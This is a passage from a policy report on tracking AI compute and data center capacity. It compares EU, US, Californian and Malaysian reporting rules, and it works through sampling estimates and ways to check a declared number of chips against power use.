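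One missing 100 MW site leaves out as much capacity as 78 missing sites of median size, and some evidence suggests that the gaps are concentrated at large sites. In the second Dutch reporting round, the 27% of reporting facilities that gave no energy figures had 48% of the floor space, so they were on average about two and a half times as large as the others.

### Operators who do not know what is in their buildings

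More than half of the data centers that reported in the first round offered colocation, in which the operator provides space, power and cooling, and customers install their own servers. The operator knows how much electricity a customer uses but may not know what equipment is using it. Yet the law makes the operator responsible for the whole report, including server and storage capacity. During the first two rounds, operators who lacked this information from some customers could report on part of the floor and state what percentage it covered.

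Dietrich reports that this worked badly. Several hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud services, refused to give data to either the database or their landlords. They also told landlords not to report any building where they were the only tenant. Some customers rejected contract clauses requiring them to supply data. Equinix, a large colocation company, required its tenants to report server capacity, but it asked for performance per watt when the rules required performance. Another operator considered sending its tenants a general request, hoping nobody would answer.

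A building with a single hyperscale tenant is a likely site for a large AI cluster, so these refusals matter more for a compute registry than one would expect from their number.

Uptime proposes that whoever operates the IT equipment should report its capacity directly to the national or EU database. Each company would file under an anonymous identifier and report how much of its equipment is in each data center. The data centers would have identifiers too. Dietrich suggests a threshold of 100 to 250 kW. It has to be lower than the threshold for sites because several tenants share a building.

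The proposal would require the company that has the information to report it. It could also expose missing reports if tenants had to state their power use. For example, if a site reported 20 MW of IT load and its tenants reported a total of only 14 MW, the agency would know to look for the other 6 MW. The drawback is that more companies would have to report and there would be a second list to maintain. For a registry of owners, the agency would also need to know which company was behind each identifier.

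Uptime's proposal would not identify who owns the chips. EU law defines a colocation customer as someone who both owns and manages the equipment. At Lake Mariner, AI XPV Platform would own the racks and Fluidstack would run them, so neither would clearly fit the definition. Under the proposal, Fluidstack would report, and AI XPV Platform would not appear unless the form also required the owner's name.

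DIGITALEUROPE proposes leaving the reporting duty where it is and having the Commission build a secure platform for landlords and tenants. Each would enter its part of a report under a shared reference number without seeing the other's data. Tenants could then report their equipment without revealing it to their landlords, which would remove one reason for withholding data. The platform would not help with tenants who also distrust the government. The association also asks that sites become subject to reporting only 12 months after they open, so a data center that opened in June 2026 would not have to report until May 2028. That delay would be far too long for a registry of AI clusters.

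### The dispute over confidentiality

The regulation requires the Commission and national governments to keep each site's data confidential and to publish only totals and averages. Jahangir (2026), in *Why the EU's Data Center Boom Is a Black Box*, discusses an investigation that found the confidentiality clause followed industry lobbying. Operators still do not trust the protection, partly because the Netherlands published the reports it received. DIGITALEUROPE complains that France, Spain and Italy also expect operators to publish site data unless they justify an exemption. It argues that even harmless-looking figures can reveal secrets. For example, dividing a site's total water use by its water use per kilowatt-hour gives the energy its IT equipment consumes.

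That arithmetic is right, and it shows why the people running a registry have to consider published figures together. But the number of Dutch reports rose by 30% after the government published the first batch, so the Dutch experience does not show that publication stops companies from reporting. Publication may have led operators to leave more fields blank, but there is no first-round figure for the Netherlands to compare with the 27% who gave no energy use.

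Campaigners object that too little of the data is public. According to TechRadar's *Most data centers are still refusing to say how much water*, journalists at Lighthouse Reports found public electricity figures for only 44 of the 186 Dutch data centers above 500 kW in late 2025. The group has filed a complaint under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information.

### The current revision

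On September 21, 2026, the European Commission published a revision of the scheme that would give every reporting data center a public label grading its energy and water efficiency. The Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026) then went to the European Parliament and the Council, which had two months to object. The first labels are due by August 15, 2027.

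The labels may bring more data centers into the database than the penalties have. In *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), Linklaters expects lenders and public purchasers to use the labels, so an operator that does not report could lose business. The incentive is weaker for a company that trains AI models in its own data centers and needs neither green loans nor government contracts.

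The labels would also create a public official list of sites. Each label would show the data center's name, operator, location and size category, under the European Commission's draft *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026). Anyone could then compare the list with a directory to estimate how many sites were missing. The label will not show total electricity consumption, according to InfoCom.

Each government would have to state by August 15 whether reporting in its country was complete. This is sensible, but the Commission's consultants found that no country could supply a full count of its data centers, so a government can confirm reporting only for the operators it knows about.

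The March draft, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/…* (2026), called for automatic checks that warn operators about likely errors as they type. A check on full-load hours, for example, would catch an operator entering watts instead of kilowatts. The draft also let operators of unfinished data centers report the figures they expected after two years of operation. This resembles the forward-looking part of the US plan but is voluntary.

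The March draft removed the two-round limit on partial reports of server capacity, which made the gap permanent for tenants' equipment. Even complete reports would reveal little about AI if, as the Commission's consultants suspect, the current measure of server capacity does not capture servers built around AI chips. DIGITALEUROPE opposes using total processing performance, the unit in the 2026 US export rule, arguing that it ignores memory and networking and that AI chips often reach only 35% to 45% of their peak speed. This is a good argument against using the unit to grade a data center's efficiency, but a weaker one against using it in a registry, which needs a consistent measure of how much hardware each company has, regardless of how well the company will use it.

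Linklaters says that a review due by the end of 2028 will consider adding indicators for IT equipment and auditing some of the reports. Operators are therefore unlikely to report AI hardware to the EU database before 2029.

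## US energy surveys that join an annual census to a monthly sample

The United States has no national counterpart to the EU database, but it could have one in 2027. On November 27, 2026, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistical agency, proposed an annual survey of every data center with at least 1 MW of computing equipment. A yearly survey is too slow to track AI clusters. To get more frequent data on the electricity industry, EIA combines annual forms for everyone with monthly forms for some, and a registry of compute owners could do the same.

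### From cryptocurrency miners to data centers

In an earlier attempt to survey large computing sites, EIA used emergency authority in 2024 to start a survey of cryptocurrency miners, whose sites are a type of data center. The Paperwork Reduction Act normally requires a federal agency to invite public comments and then get approval from the White House budget office before sending out a new form. According to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use*, the survey stopped after two mining companies sued, claiming it was rushed and invasive.

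EIA launched three voluntary pilot surveys on March 25, 2026. It identified 196 companies operating data centers in Texas, Washington state, and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, area, and planned to ask each about at least one site (EIA, 2026). Companies in the two states would fill in a web form, while interviewers would meet those in the Washington, DC, area in person. The questions covered energy sources, electricity consumption, site characteristics, server metrics and cooling.

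Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley asked EIA for a mandatory data center survey. EIA replied that voluntary pilots were the most cost-effective way to learn which questions would produce good data. It expected to finish the pilots by September 30, 2026, and planned to develop a mandatory survey afterwards. *Energy Information Administration announces plans for a mandatory data center survey* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) describes this as the agency's first announcement of such a plan.

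EIA does not appear to have published the results of the pilots, so it is unclear how many of the 196 companies answered. That number would show how many operators cooperate when a survey is voluntary.

If EIA collects its first national data in 2027, three years will have passed since the survey of cryptocurrency miners. The lawsuit probably explains only part of that delay. But the comment period for the new survey lasts only 60 days, and an agency that skipped the comment period when setting up a registry could easily lose more time than that in court.

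### What Form EIA-872 would collect

The new form is EIA-872, the Data Center Energy Consumption Survey. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that EIA expects 1,400 respondents to spend a total of 12,200 hours on it each year, at a cost of $1,158,268. That is about 8.7 hours per response, or roughly a tenth of the time the Commerce Department expected a company to spend on its reports each quarter.

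The 1 MW threshold refers to the design capacity of the IT equipment and is enough for about 800 H100s. According to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a reporting site can be a separate building or a clearly marked-off area that houses computing equipment, along with its backup power and cooling. A campus whose buildings share power and cooling systems also counts as a site. This suits AI clusters, which can span several buildings, and should stop owners from getting below the threshold by treating each building as a separate site.

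EIA plans to carry out the survey in 2027 and ask about the preceding year. A cluster that starts running in January 2027 would therefore first appear in the 2028 survey.

It is unclear whether companies would have to answer. Voltgrid News found nothing on this in EIA's Federal Register notice, although the agency had told the senators that it was planning a mandatory survey. This matters because only about a third of the EU's estimated data centers took part in the first round of reporting there, despite a legal duty to report.

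The notice also doesn't list any questions. It mentions energy consumption and energy-related physical and operational characteristics, so nothing in it suggests that EIA would ask who owns the chips.

EIA would publish only totals, under a 2018 law on confidential statistics. That law restricts individual answers to statistical uses, so officials who enforce export controls could not use the forms to find out who holds AI chips. The restriction probably makes companies more willing to answer, but it also means a registry of owners would need its own legal basis, even if its form looked much like EIA's.

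The Data Center Oversight Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in October 2026, would come closer to such a registry. Under the bill, EIA would collect and publish information about existing and proposed data centers, including who owns them (Edwards, 2026, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*). A company that failed to report, or reported incomplete or misleading information, could be fined up to $1 million a day. That would worry even the largest owners, unlike the $10,000 maximum in the Commerce Department's plan. But at Lake Mariner, EIA might get the names of TeraWulf's project companies and miss AI XPV Platform.

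### What utilities will report about data centers

EIA will also get information about data centers from their electricity suppliers. In early December 2026, President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a law mainly about permits for energy projects, according to The Post Millennial's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act signed by Trump* (2026). The Act requires EIA to revise Form 861, its annual form for companies that sell or deliver electricity, to cover computing loads, according to 商傳媒. Utilities would have to report the electricity they sell to data centers separately, according to a fact sheet from Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the bill's sponsors, cited in Edwards's *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (2026).

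ARI's *Information is Power* (2026) had urged Congress in June to make EIA set up mandatory reporting of data center electricity use. It argued that researchers had so little primary data that their estimates of the energy used by one language model query ranged from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours. The new duty meets only part of that request, since a utility can report how much electricity it sold to a data center but not how the equipment inside used it. But utilities already file Form 861 and have no obvious reason to hide a customer.

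The sales figures could show whether data centers are missing from EIA-872. If utilities in a state reported selling 40 terawatt-hours to data centers in a year and the data centers there reported buying 34, EIA would know to look for sites with a combined load of about 685 MW, but it would not know where they were.

The comparison works only if both forms cover the same sites. Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026) describes a version of the bill in which the reporting provision covers customers whose main purpose is to house computing equipment and excludes equipment that is ancillary to another business. A hospital with a separate 2 MW server area might therefore have to file EIA-872 without counting as a data center on Form 861. A site below 1 MW could count on Form 861 without having to file EIA-872. Electricity that a data center generates for itself would not appear in a utility's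 sales.

Another recent measure is more promising for finding large sites by name. 商傳媒 reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate power transmission, has approved a plan that requires utilities to report customers of 50 MW or more to a large-load registry. The plan covers PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States. A load of 50 MW corresponds to about 40,000 H100s, so few clusters able to train a frontier model would fall below the threshold.

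### How EIA counts the electricity industry

EIA runs ten surveys of the electricity industry. EIA (2025) estimates that respondents spend 251,092 hours a year on them, or about 2.5 hours per response. The agency has both annual and monthly forms for generators, electricity sales and power plant operations.

| Subject | Annual respondents | Monthly respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Generators (Form 860) | about 7,500 | 508 with changes coming up |
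| Electricity sales (Form 861) | 1,735 large companies and 1,692 small ones | a sample of 650 |
| Plant operations (Form 923) | 11,142 plants that do not report monthly | 3,579 |

Form 861 is the clearest example of a census joined to a sample. All of the roughly 3,400 companies report once a year, and 650 also report sales and revenue every month. Small companies usually fill in a short annual form, but every eight years they must complete the long one. EIA uses those answers to estimate the figures it does not collect from them in the years between.

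Eight years is a reasonable interval for a small utility, whose customers and power lines change slowly. It would be far too long for small owners of AI chips, because at the rate of improvement Epoch AI estimates, a dollar would buy about 24 times as much computing by the end of the interval.

Form 860 records the country's generators. The annual version covers every existing unit and planned ones, some up to ten years before they are due to start. The monthly version goes only to companies that expect to start a new generator within 12 months or finish modifying an existing one within a month. As a result, about 7,000 respondents do not have to report every month that nothing has changed.

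A compute registry could likewise ask for monthly reports only from owners with a cluster under construction. This works for EIA because owners usually report a planned power plant on the annual form long before it starts running. But an AI company can decide on a cluster and finish it between two annual reports, so the registry would need another way to find out about the project. For example, the law could require owners to start reporting as soon as they sign a large contract for chips or power.

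On Form 923, EIA collects data from some power plants monthly and from the rest annually. The monthly plants do not fill in the annual form, though many of them answer a supplementary one. This avoids asking a plant for the same figures twice. A registry could likewise have its largest owners report monthly and use their December report as their entry in the annual census.

EIA also receives an annual inventory of generating units from each of 63 balancing authorities, the organizations that keep supply and demand equal on their part of the grid. Matching these inventories with Form 860 could reveal units missing from either list. Even so, EIA proposed in 2025 to enlarge the frames for its generator and power plant forms to include all new units. If the frames need enlarging for power plants, which take years to build, the frame for AI clusters will need much more frequent updates.

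The agency is now adding shorter, more frequent surveys in other industries too. Since 1988 it has surveyed manufacturers' energy use every four years, with a form that has grown to more than 250 questions. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) proposes an annual form of about 60 questions, which 4,500 manufacturing sites would each complete in just under two hours. EIA would keep the long form and use the short one to update a few key figures between the four-yearly surveys.

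### Estimating a total every month

A registry could use the same approach to publish a national total every month. The large owners and a random sample of the small ones would report monthly, and the agency would estimate the rest from the sample.

It could simply take the average holding in the sample and multiply by the number of small owners. A better method is to measure how much the sampled owners have grown since the census and assume that the other small owners have grown at the same rate:

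estimated total = *L* + *X* × (*y* / *x*)

Here *L* is what the large owners hold this month and *X* is what all the small owners held at the last census. The sampled owners hold *y* this month and held *x* at the census.

In a second invented country, the census finds that 40 large owners hold 18 million H100-equivalents (90%) and 1,400 small owners hold the other 2 million (10%). The agency samples 100 of the small owners, who together held 180,000 at the census. Some months later, those 100 hold 234,000, an increase of 30%, and the large owners report 27 million. Applying the 30% increase to all the small owners gives an estimate of 2.6 million for them and a national total of 29.6 million.

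If the agency had ignored the census and multiplied the sample's 234,000 by 14, it would have estimated almost 3.3 million for the small owners. The sampled owners happened to be bigger than average, and the agency uses their census figures to correct for that.

How far a sample is likely to miss by chance depends on its size and on how much the owners differ. The usual measure is the standard error. An estimate falls within one standard error of the truth about two-thirds of the time, and within two about 95% of the time. For the simpler method, as a share of the national total, it is

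*w* × (*s* / *m*) × √((1 − *n*/*N*) / *n*),

where *w* is the small owners' share of capacity, *m* is their average holding and *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely their holdings vary. *N* is the number of small owners and *n* the number in the sample. If the standard deviation is twice the average, the calculation for the invented country is 0.10 × 2 × 0.096, or about 2% of total capacity.

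As in the first invented country, that accuracy depends on always including the large owners. If the agency instead drew 140 owners at random from all 1,440, the standard error would be about 43% (assuming the 40 large owners are equal in size).

Using growth since the census reduces the error further, because the sizes of the small owners then matter less than how far each owner departs from the average growth rate. In the formula, *s* becomes the standard deviation of the differences between owners' actual holdings and those predicted by average growth. If *s* is half the average holding, the standard error for the national total falls to about 0.4%. The improvement would be smaller if most small owners bought nothing while a few doubled their fleets, which is quite possible when chips arrive in large batches.

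### What the monthly reports would cost

If all 1,440 owners had to complete an 8.7-hour form every month, they would spend about 150,000 hours a year on it. If they instead completed that form once a year, and the 40 large owners and the 100 sampled ones also completed a one-hour form each month, the total would be about 14,200 hours, with about 12,500 for the annual forms and 1,680 for the monthly ones. One hour seems reasonable for a form that covers only the number, type and location of the chips, given that EIA expects manufacturers to answer 60 questions in less than two hours.

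Most of this saving comes from shortening the form. Even if the agency sent the one-hour form to every owner each month, the total would be only about 29,800 hours.

| Small owners who report monthly | Reporting hours a year, including the annual form | Standard error with the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 13,300 | 4.0% |
| 100 | 14,200 | 1.9% |
| 400 | 17,800 | 0.8% |
| 1,400 | 29,800 | none |

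Expanding monthly reporting from a sample of 100 owners to every owner would add 12 hours a year for each of the 1,300 additional owners. That totals 15,600 hours a year, worth about $1.5 million at the hourly rate EIA uses. A government that needs an up-to-date entry for every owner might well find this worthwhile. If it needs only a national total, the extra reporting would remove an error that is already small.

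The agency's own workload could be a stronger reason to sample. Without a sample, it would have to process 17,280 monthly forms a year instead of 1,680, and follow up with every owner who was late. At half an hour per form, processing would take 8,640 hours, or about four full-time employees, compared with 840 hours for the sample. With a fixed staff, the extra forms could leave less time to check reports from the 40 owners who hold most of the chips.

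### Owners the monthly estimate would miss

The standard error covers only the random error from sampling owners on the list, so the published margin of error would not reveal that an owner was missing from it. Suppose that, two months after the census, a new company in the invented country opens a cluster of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, about the size of Colossus 2. The agency does not know about the company, so it sends no form. By the time the estimate is 29.6 million, it is about 5% too low, a much larger error than the 0.4% that chance would explain.

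The next census will miss the company too unless the agency first corrects its survey frame, using records such as utilities' reports of large loads, building permits and chip makers' sales. EIA proposed in 2025 to end a similar collection of sales data, its survey of solar panel shipments, because it judged that the data no longer justified the burden. Data on AI chip sales should be easier to justify, since a few manufacturers could account for most of the supply.

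After the agency corrects its list of owners, it can also use the census to check its monthly estimates. Suppose the census finds 31.2 million H100-equivalents in a month for which the agency had estimated 29.6 million. If the new company holds 1.5 million of the missing 1.6 million, the sample gave a good estimate for the owners already on the list, and nearly all the error came from leaving that company off it. The agency can then correct its estimates for earlier months by adding the company's chips from the date they started running.

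The estimate can also go wrong when a small owner suddenly becomes large. If one of the 1,400 small owners buys 500,000 H100-equivalents, there is a 93% chance that it is not in the sample and the estimate misses the purchase. If it is in the sample, the formula treats its growth as typical of small owners and adds about 5.6 million to the national total. The agency should move such an owner into the group that always reports and count its chips once. To learn about purchases by owners outside the sample, it would need a rule that requires anyone who crosses a certain size to report within a few weeks.

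Missing reports matter most among the large owners. In the example, the 40 large owners average 675,000 H100-equivalents each by the time of the estimate, so a single refusal leaves out about 2% of the national total. The agency could fill the gap by assuming the owner grew as fast as the other 39, but AI companies expand at such different rates that this would be little better than a guess. It would do better to put most of its enforcement effort into those 40 owners. It would also need random checks to find owners who report on time but understate their holdings.

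Even if the national total is accurate, 1,300 of the 1,440 entries would not change between censuses. Those owners held only about 9% of capacity at the census, but an official tracing smuggled chips may be interested in small buyers like them.

The agency could update more of these entries in the same number of hours by choosing a different 100 small owners each month. In the 11 months between censuses, 1,100 of the 1,400 would report once. The monthly totals would be about as accurate as before, because the agency would still compare each owner with its own census entry. But monthly changes would be harder to measure, because the figures would come from different companies.

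Many of the hours spent on rotation would also go to owners who had bought nothing. If the registry needs current names, a more efficient design would require owners to report any purchase or sale above a set size within 30 days, and use the annual census to find owners who failed to report.

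## Disclosure duties for data centers in California and Malaysia

A new California law requires an annual report, plus reports that a data center must file when something changes. The law covers buildings and their electricity use but not chips. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centers would have to disclose how many graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of AI chip that Nvidia makes) they import.

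### When California data centers must report

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California law, AB 1577, on September 21, 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1577* (2026), applies to data centers with an electrical capacity of at least 10 MW, enough for about 8,000 H100s. It exempts publicly owned facilities and publicly funded sites for research or national security. Covered data centers report at three stages.

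| Stage | Recipient | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Applying for a discretionary permit | City or county | Estimates of annual energy use, on-site generation and noise |
| Switching on the power, and after any "substantive change" | California Energy Commission | Name, address, contact details, opening month, floor area, expected peak capacity and on-site generation |
| At least once a year afterwards | California Energy Commission | Maximum load, installed IT capacity, energy use, cooling overhead, on-site generation, fuel, refrigerants and energy storage |

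The permit application gives the earliest warning because it comes before construction. But the estimates go to the city or county, and the law does not require local agencies to pass them on to the commission, the state's energy planning agency.

Once the site is running, a new operator or a larger power connection would count as a change to the opening report. The opening report doesn't cover chips, so a tenant could replace every H100 in the building with a newer model without triggering an update.

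Although California's report is annual, most of its figures are monthly, so it would show the month in which a site suddenly grew. The EU's form averages that growth over the year. California's commission would learn of the jump late, but it could then correct its totals for the months in between.

California's law lets the commission set the reporting deadlines and gives no date by which it must start collecting reports. But the law requires the state's 2029 energy policy report to assess data center loads, so the commission will presumably want data before then. The law also sets no fine for failing to report, which California may regret given the EU's experience with weak enforcement.

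The bill was stricter at first. An analysis by the California Legislature describes a version with a threshold of 500 kW, and an analysis by the California State Assembly describes monthly reports of capacity and energy use. According to GovTech's *Legislators Weigh New Reporting Requirements for Data Centers*, opponents said the bill would threaten smaller operations and duplicate the state's existing studies of electricity demand and environmental reviews of projects. They also asked why the state should single out data centers.

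Raising the threshold to 10 MW addressed the complaint about smaller operations while losing little information useful for tracking frontier training. Dropping monthly reports was a worse compromise, because operators still have to compile the monthly figures. They make fewer filings but do almost as much measuring, and the state can wait up to a year longer for the data. The complaint about duplication is reasonable where a utility already has the same numbers, and the final law directs the commission to try to reduce duplicate filings.

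### Whose name goes on the California report

AB 1577 places the duty on the "owner or operator", which it defines as whoever is "responsible for overseeing daily operations for the entire data center facility". Despite the word "owner", this means the company that runs the building, regardless of who rents space or keeps equipment there.

If Lake Mariner were in California, TeraWulf or Fluidstack would file the report, depending on which oversees the whole site. The form has no field for the racks' owner, AI XPV Platform, or their user, Anthropic. The earlier version called for contact details for both the data center's owner and its operator. That might still have missed AI XPV Platform, but it would have given the state two companies to question instead of one.

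Naming one company per data center is enough if that company owns the building, runs it and owns all the chips in it. But a company with 5,000 H100s in each of ten rented buildings could hold 50,000 chips without appearing in any report. The commission could learn much more from one extra field listing every tenant that uses more than, say, 1 MW, though the tenants themselves would have to name the owners of their equipment.

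The commission's annual publication must be anonymized and aggregated, so the public will not see even the operators' names and can't use it to look for missing sites.

### Why Malaysia wants to count imported chips

Malaysia's plan responds to smuggling. On November 12, 2026, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said some parties had rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported GPUs and later re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). A lease gives a shipment a plausible destination, and Malaysia had no system for checking whether the chips stayed there.

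Johari was more cautious six days later, saying that Malaysia had not yet received evidence that tenants had re-exported chips in breach of US rules (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*). On November 30, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte confirmed that a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips found in Shanghai had originally gone to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) adds that Gigabyte said it had the necessary export permits and a signed agreement barring resale to restricted destinations.

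Malaysia already had an export rule when that rack arrived. Since July 2025, anyone exporting high-performance US AI chips has had to get a permit and notify the government at least 30 days in advance, according to Bloomberg Law's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025). The rule relies on exporters to report their own shipments, so it misses smugglers, and officials had no list of imported chips to check against. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," Johari told Parliament on December 1. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that he asked the United States for a list of the importers, partly to create records in a public registry.

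Import records would let the government calculate how many chips a company should still have, by subtracting those it has exported with a permit, sold or scrapped from those it has imported. If a tenant has imported 10,000 GPUs and recorded no exports, sales or disposals, an inspector should find 10,000.

### What Malaysia has not decided

Malaysia's government wants to know each data center's location, electricity use and number of GPUs, and which operators and hyperscalers are behind it. The duty would cover only GPUs that are subject to US export controls, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). That would keep the registry small but let Washington determine what Malaysia records. If the United States relaxed its controls on a chip, new imports of it would no longer appear in the registry, even though the chip would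 be as capable as before. A law worded to cover only GPUs would also miss Google's TPUs.

Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* notes that Johari did not say whether operators would have to disclose chip models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect sites. Reporting the model would add almost no work, because an operator must know it to tell whether a chip is under US controls. Reporting serial numbers would take more effort, but Gigabyte used them to trace the Shanghai rack to its Malaysian buyer. Without inspections, a dishonest company could keep reporting chips that had left the country.

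It is unclear how often disclosures in Malaysia would be updated. Johari has said only that the ministry will collect customer information "on an ongoing basis". *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that companies planning a data center would disclose the number of GPUs when they apply, whereas Tom's Hardware describes monitoring throughout a site's life. An application can give only the planned number of GPUs, and 55 of the 117 projects that Malaysia has approved are already operating.

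An annual count of chips on site would be a poor way to catch re-exports. A tenant that imported 1,000 chips in February and shipped them out in June could truthfully report none in December. Requiring a report within, say, 14 days of each delivery and each departure would work better.

The plan may also put the duty on the wrong company. Johari says tenants re-exported the hardware, but the plan would require data center operators to report. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Star that colocation operators may have little idea who uses the computing capacity in their buildings, and that most operators are bound by confidentiality agreements. Tan wants the government to set up a secure reporting channel first, and warns that the new regulations could delay some projects. If importers reported each delivery and operators confirmed that it arrived, operators wouldn't be asked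 for information they don't have.

Malaysia's Digital Ministry expects to bring its data center bill to Parliament in 2027 if the government approves it. Until then, the US government may have better records of some chips in Malaysia than Malaysia does because, according to The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026), suppliers file monthly reports under the new US export rule.

### What power use reveals about the number of chips

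Malaysia could use electricity figures to check the number of chips a data center declares, but Tom's Hardware argues that it is "virtually impossible" to determine that number accurately from power use alone.

An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts, and a B200, from Nvidia's next generation, has one of 1,000 watts. Suppose that the other equipment in the servers and network adds 75% to this, which brings the total to 1.225 kW per H100 and 1.75 kW per B200. The site also needs power for cooling and other overhead. Operators measure that with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy a site uses divided by the energy its IT equipment uses. Assume a PUE of 1.2 for an efficient site and 1.5 for a less efficient one. The number of chips is then

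100,000 kW / (kW per chip × PUE).

| Chip | Chips at a PUE of 1.2 | Chips at a PUE of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 68,000 | 54,000 |
| B200 | 48,000 | 38,000 |

The highest figure is about 1.8 times the lowest, so Tom's Hardware is right that power alone doesn't give an accurate count. If the agency also knew the PUE, which California will collect, the highest figure would be only 1.4 times the lowest. If it knew the chip model too, the main unknown would be how much power the other equipment uses. If that equipment adds 60% to 90% to the chips' power, an efficient site full of H100s would hold between 63,000 and 74,000 of them, within about 10% of the estimate in the table.

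Computing capacity is harder to infer. A B200 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so the efficient site would have about 110,000 H100-equivalents if it held B200s and 68,000 if it held H100s. An official who guessed the wrong model would overestimate either the number of chips or the computing capacity and underestimate the other.

The table also assumes that every chip runs at full power. If the equipment averaged 70% of its rated power, an efficient site drawing 100 MW could hold 97,000 H100s. The maximum load over a month is a better guide to the number of chips than average energy use, because it is closer to what the equipment draws when busy. California's form includes both measures.

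Power data would be most useful for checking a number that a company has already declared. Suppose an operator declares 40,000 B200s at a site with a PUE of 1.2. With every chip at full power, the site would need 84 MW. If its load never exceeded 15 MW all year, most of the chips must have been idle, in storage or somewhere else. The gap would be a good reason to send an inspector, but it would not prove smuggling, because chips can be installed long after they are imported, as Tom's Hardware notes.

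This test would not detect small diversions. On the same assumptions, a rack of 72 B200s draws about 150 kW, or 0.15% of the power of a 100 MW site. The rack in Shanghai held newer chips, but even if it drew twice as much power, its absence would not be noticeable in a large site's electricity figures. With an uncertainty of 10%, about 65 racks could disappear from a 100 MW site full of B200s before the loss was clear from the figures. A careful smuggler could hide a bigger loss by running other equipment in place of the missing racks.

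Malaysia also plans to bill operators for electricity capacity they reserve but don't use. The policy is meant to stop companies from reserving power years before they need it, and it would also make reserved capacity a better guide to a site's real size.

### Two federal bills

Two bills in Congress would require operators of large data centers across the United States to report annually. Neither would require regular reports of who owns the chips or how many there are.

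| | S. 5054 | H.R. 9183 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 25 MW or more (about 20,000 H100s) | More than 50 MW (about 40,000 H100s), AI sites only |
| Before opening | Estimates due 180 days ahead | Nothing |
| Annual report | Water, electricity and backup power | Full range of environmental impacts |
| Penalty | Up to $50,000 a day for negligence, $100,000 if knowing | No fixed amount, and only after six months without a report |

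Senator Mark Warner introduced S. 5054, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, in July. The bill would require advance notice earlier than any disclosure the state government receives under California's law. A company able to build a site in four months would have to file its estimates two months before starting work. If it decided on the project only when construction began, it would disclose 60 days late, which could cost it $6 million. A company buying 20,000 AI chips might well accept that cost.

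The annual reports would be much slower. Each would be due by December 31 and cover the previous calendar year, so even the figures for the last day of that year could be a year old when filed and two years old when the next report replaced them. For a fleet that quadruples every year, those figures would show 25% of the true size when filed and about 6% by the time they were replaced.

S. 5054 would address confidentiality agreements like those Tan describes in Malaysia by voiding any clause that prevented a required disclosure. The government could also request information from utilities, and would have to publish the reports. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) objects that the bill names no federal regulator to collect the fines, and warns that negligence penalties could apply to misleading forecasts. Under the bill's text, however, negligence penalties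 apply only to a failure to file, and the penalty for a false or misleading report applies only if the operator knew it was false or misleading.

In June, Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced H.R. 9183, the *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026*. The Senate version, S. 4727, would have the Environmental Protection Agency study ownership and leasing arrangements at AI data centers, but only as part of a single report to Congress.

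S. 5054 went to the Senate Finance Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5054 (119th)* (2026). King & Spalding thinks it is unlikely to pass in its current form this session. H.R. 9183 is before two House committees. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless they pass first. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) suggests that mandatory reporting will have better prospects in the next Congress, because Democrats will control the House and Barragán sits on one of the two House committees.

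## Company-ownership registries in Britain and the United States

The owner listed for an AI chip in a registry may be a company set up to borrow money and hold the hardware. Britain and the United States have both tried to find out who owns or controls such companies. Britain switched from requiring yearly reports to requiring reports within weeks of a change. The US government estimated what similar updates would cost 32.6 million companies, began collecting reports, and then exempted nearly all of those companies.

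### Legal owners and beneficial owners

The legal owner of the racks at Lake Mariner would be AI XPV Platform, a separate company whose lenders can claim the racks if Anthropic stops paying rent. A beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls a company. If a bank holds shares for a client, the bank appears on the list of shareholders, but the client is the beneficial owner.

Britain's register lists "people with significant control". The *Post-Implementation Review of the People with Significant Control Register* (2019), by BEIS, the business department of the time, defines them as individuals who hold more than 25% of the shares or votes, have the right to appoint or remove most of the board, or otherwise have significant influence or control. The US test, set out in *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirements* (2022) by FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that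 fights financial crime, covered anyone with substantial control or with 25% or more of the company. A company with four equal shareholders would have reported all four in the United States, but might have had nobody to report in Britain.

Neither test suits AI XPV Platform. Anthropic rents the racks and need not own any part of the company, so an accurate report could omit Anthropic. If no investor held a quarter of the company, the report might not name any investors either. A compute registry would be more useful if it recorded who decides what runs on the chips, who can sell or move them, and who takes control of them after a default. It could usually trace ownership only as far as the parent company, since export officials need to know which corporate group is buying chips but rarely which individuals own shares in it.

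### Britain's switch from yearly to event-driven updates

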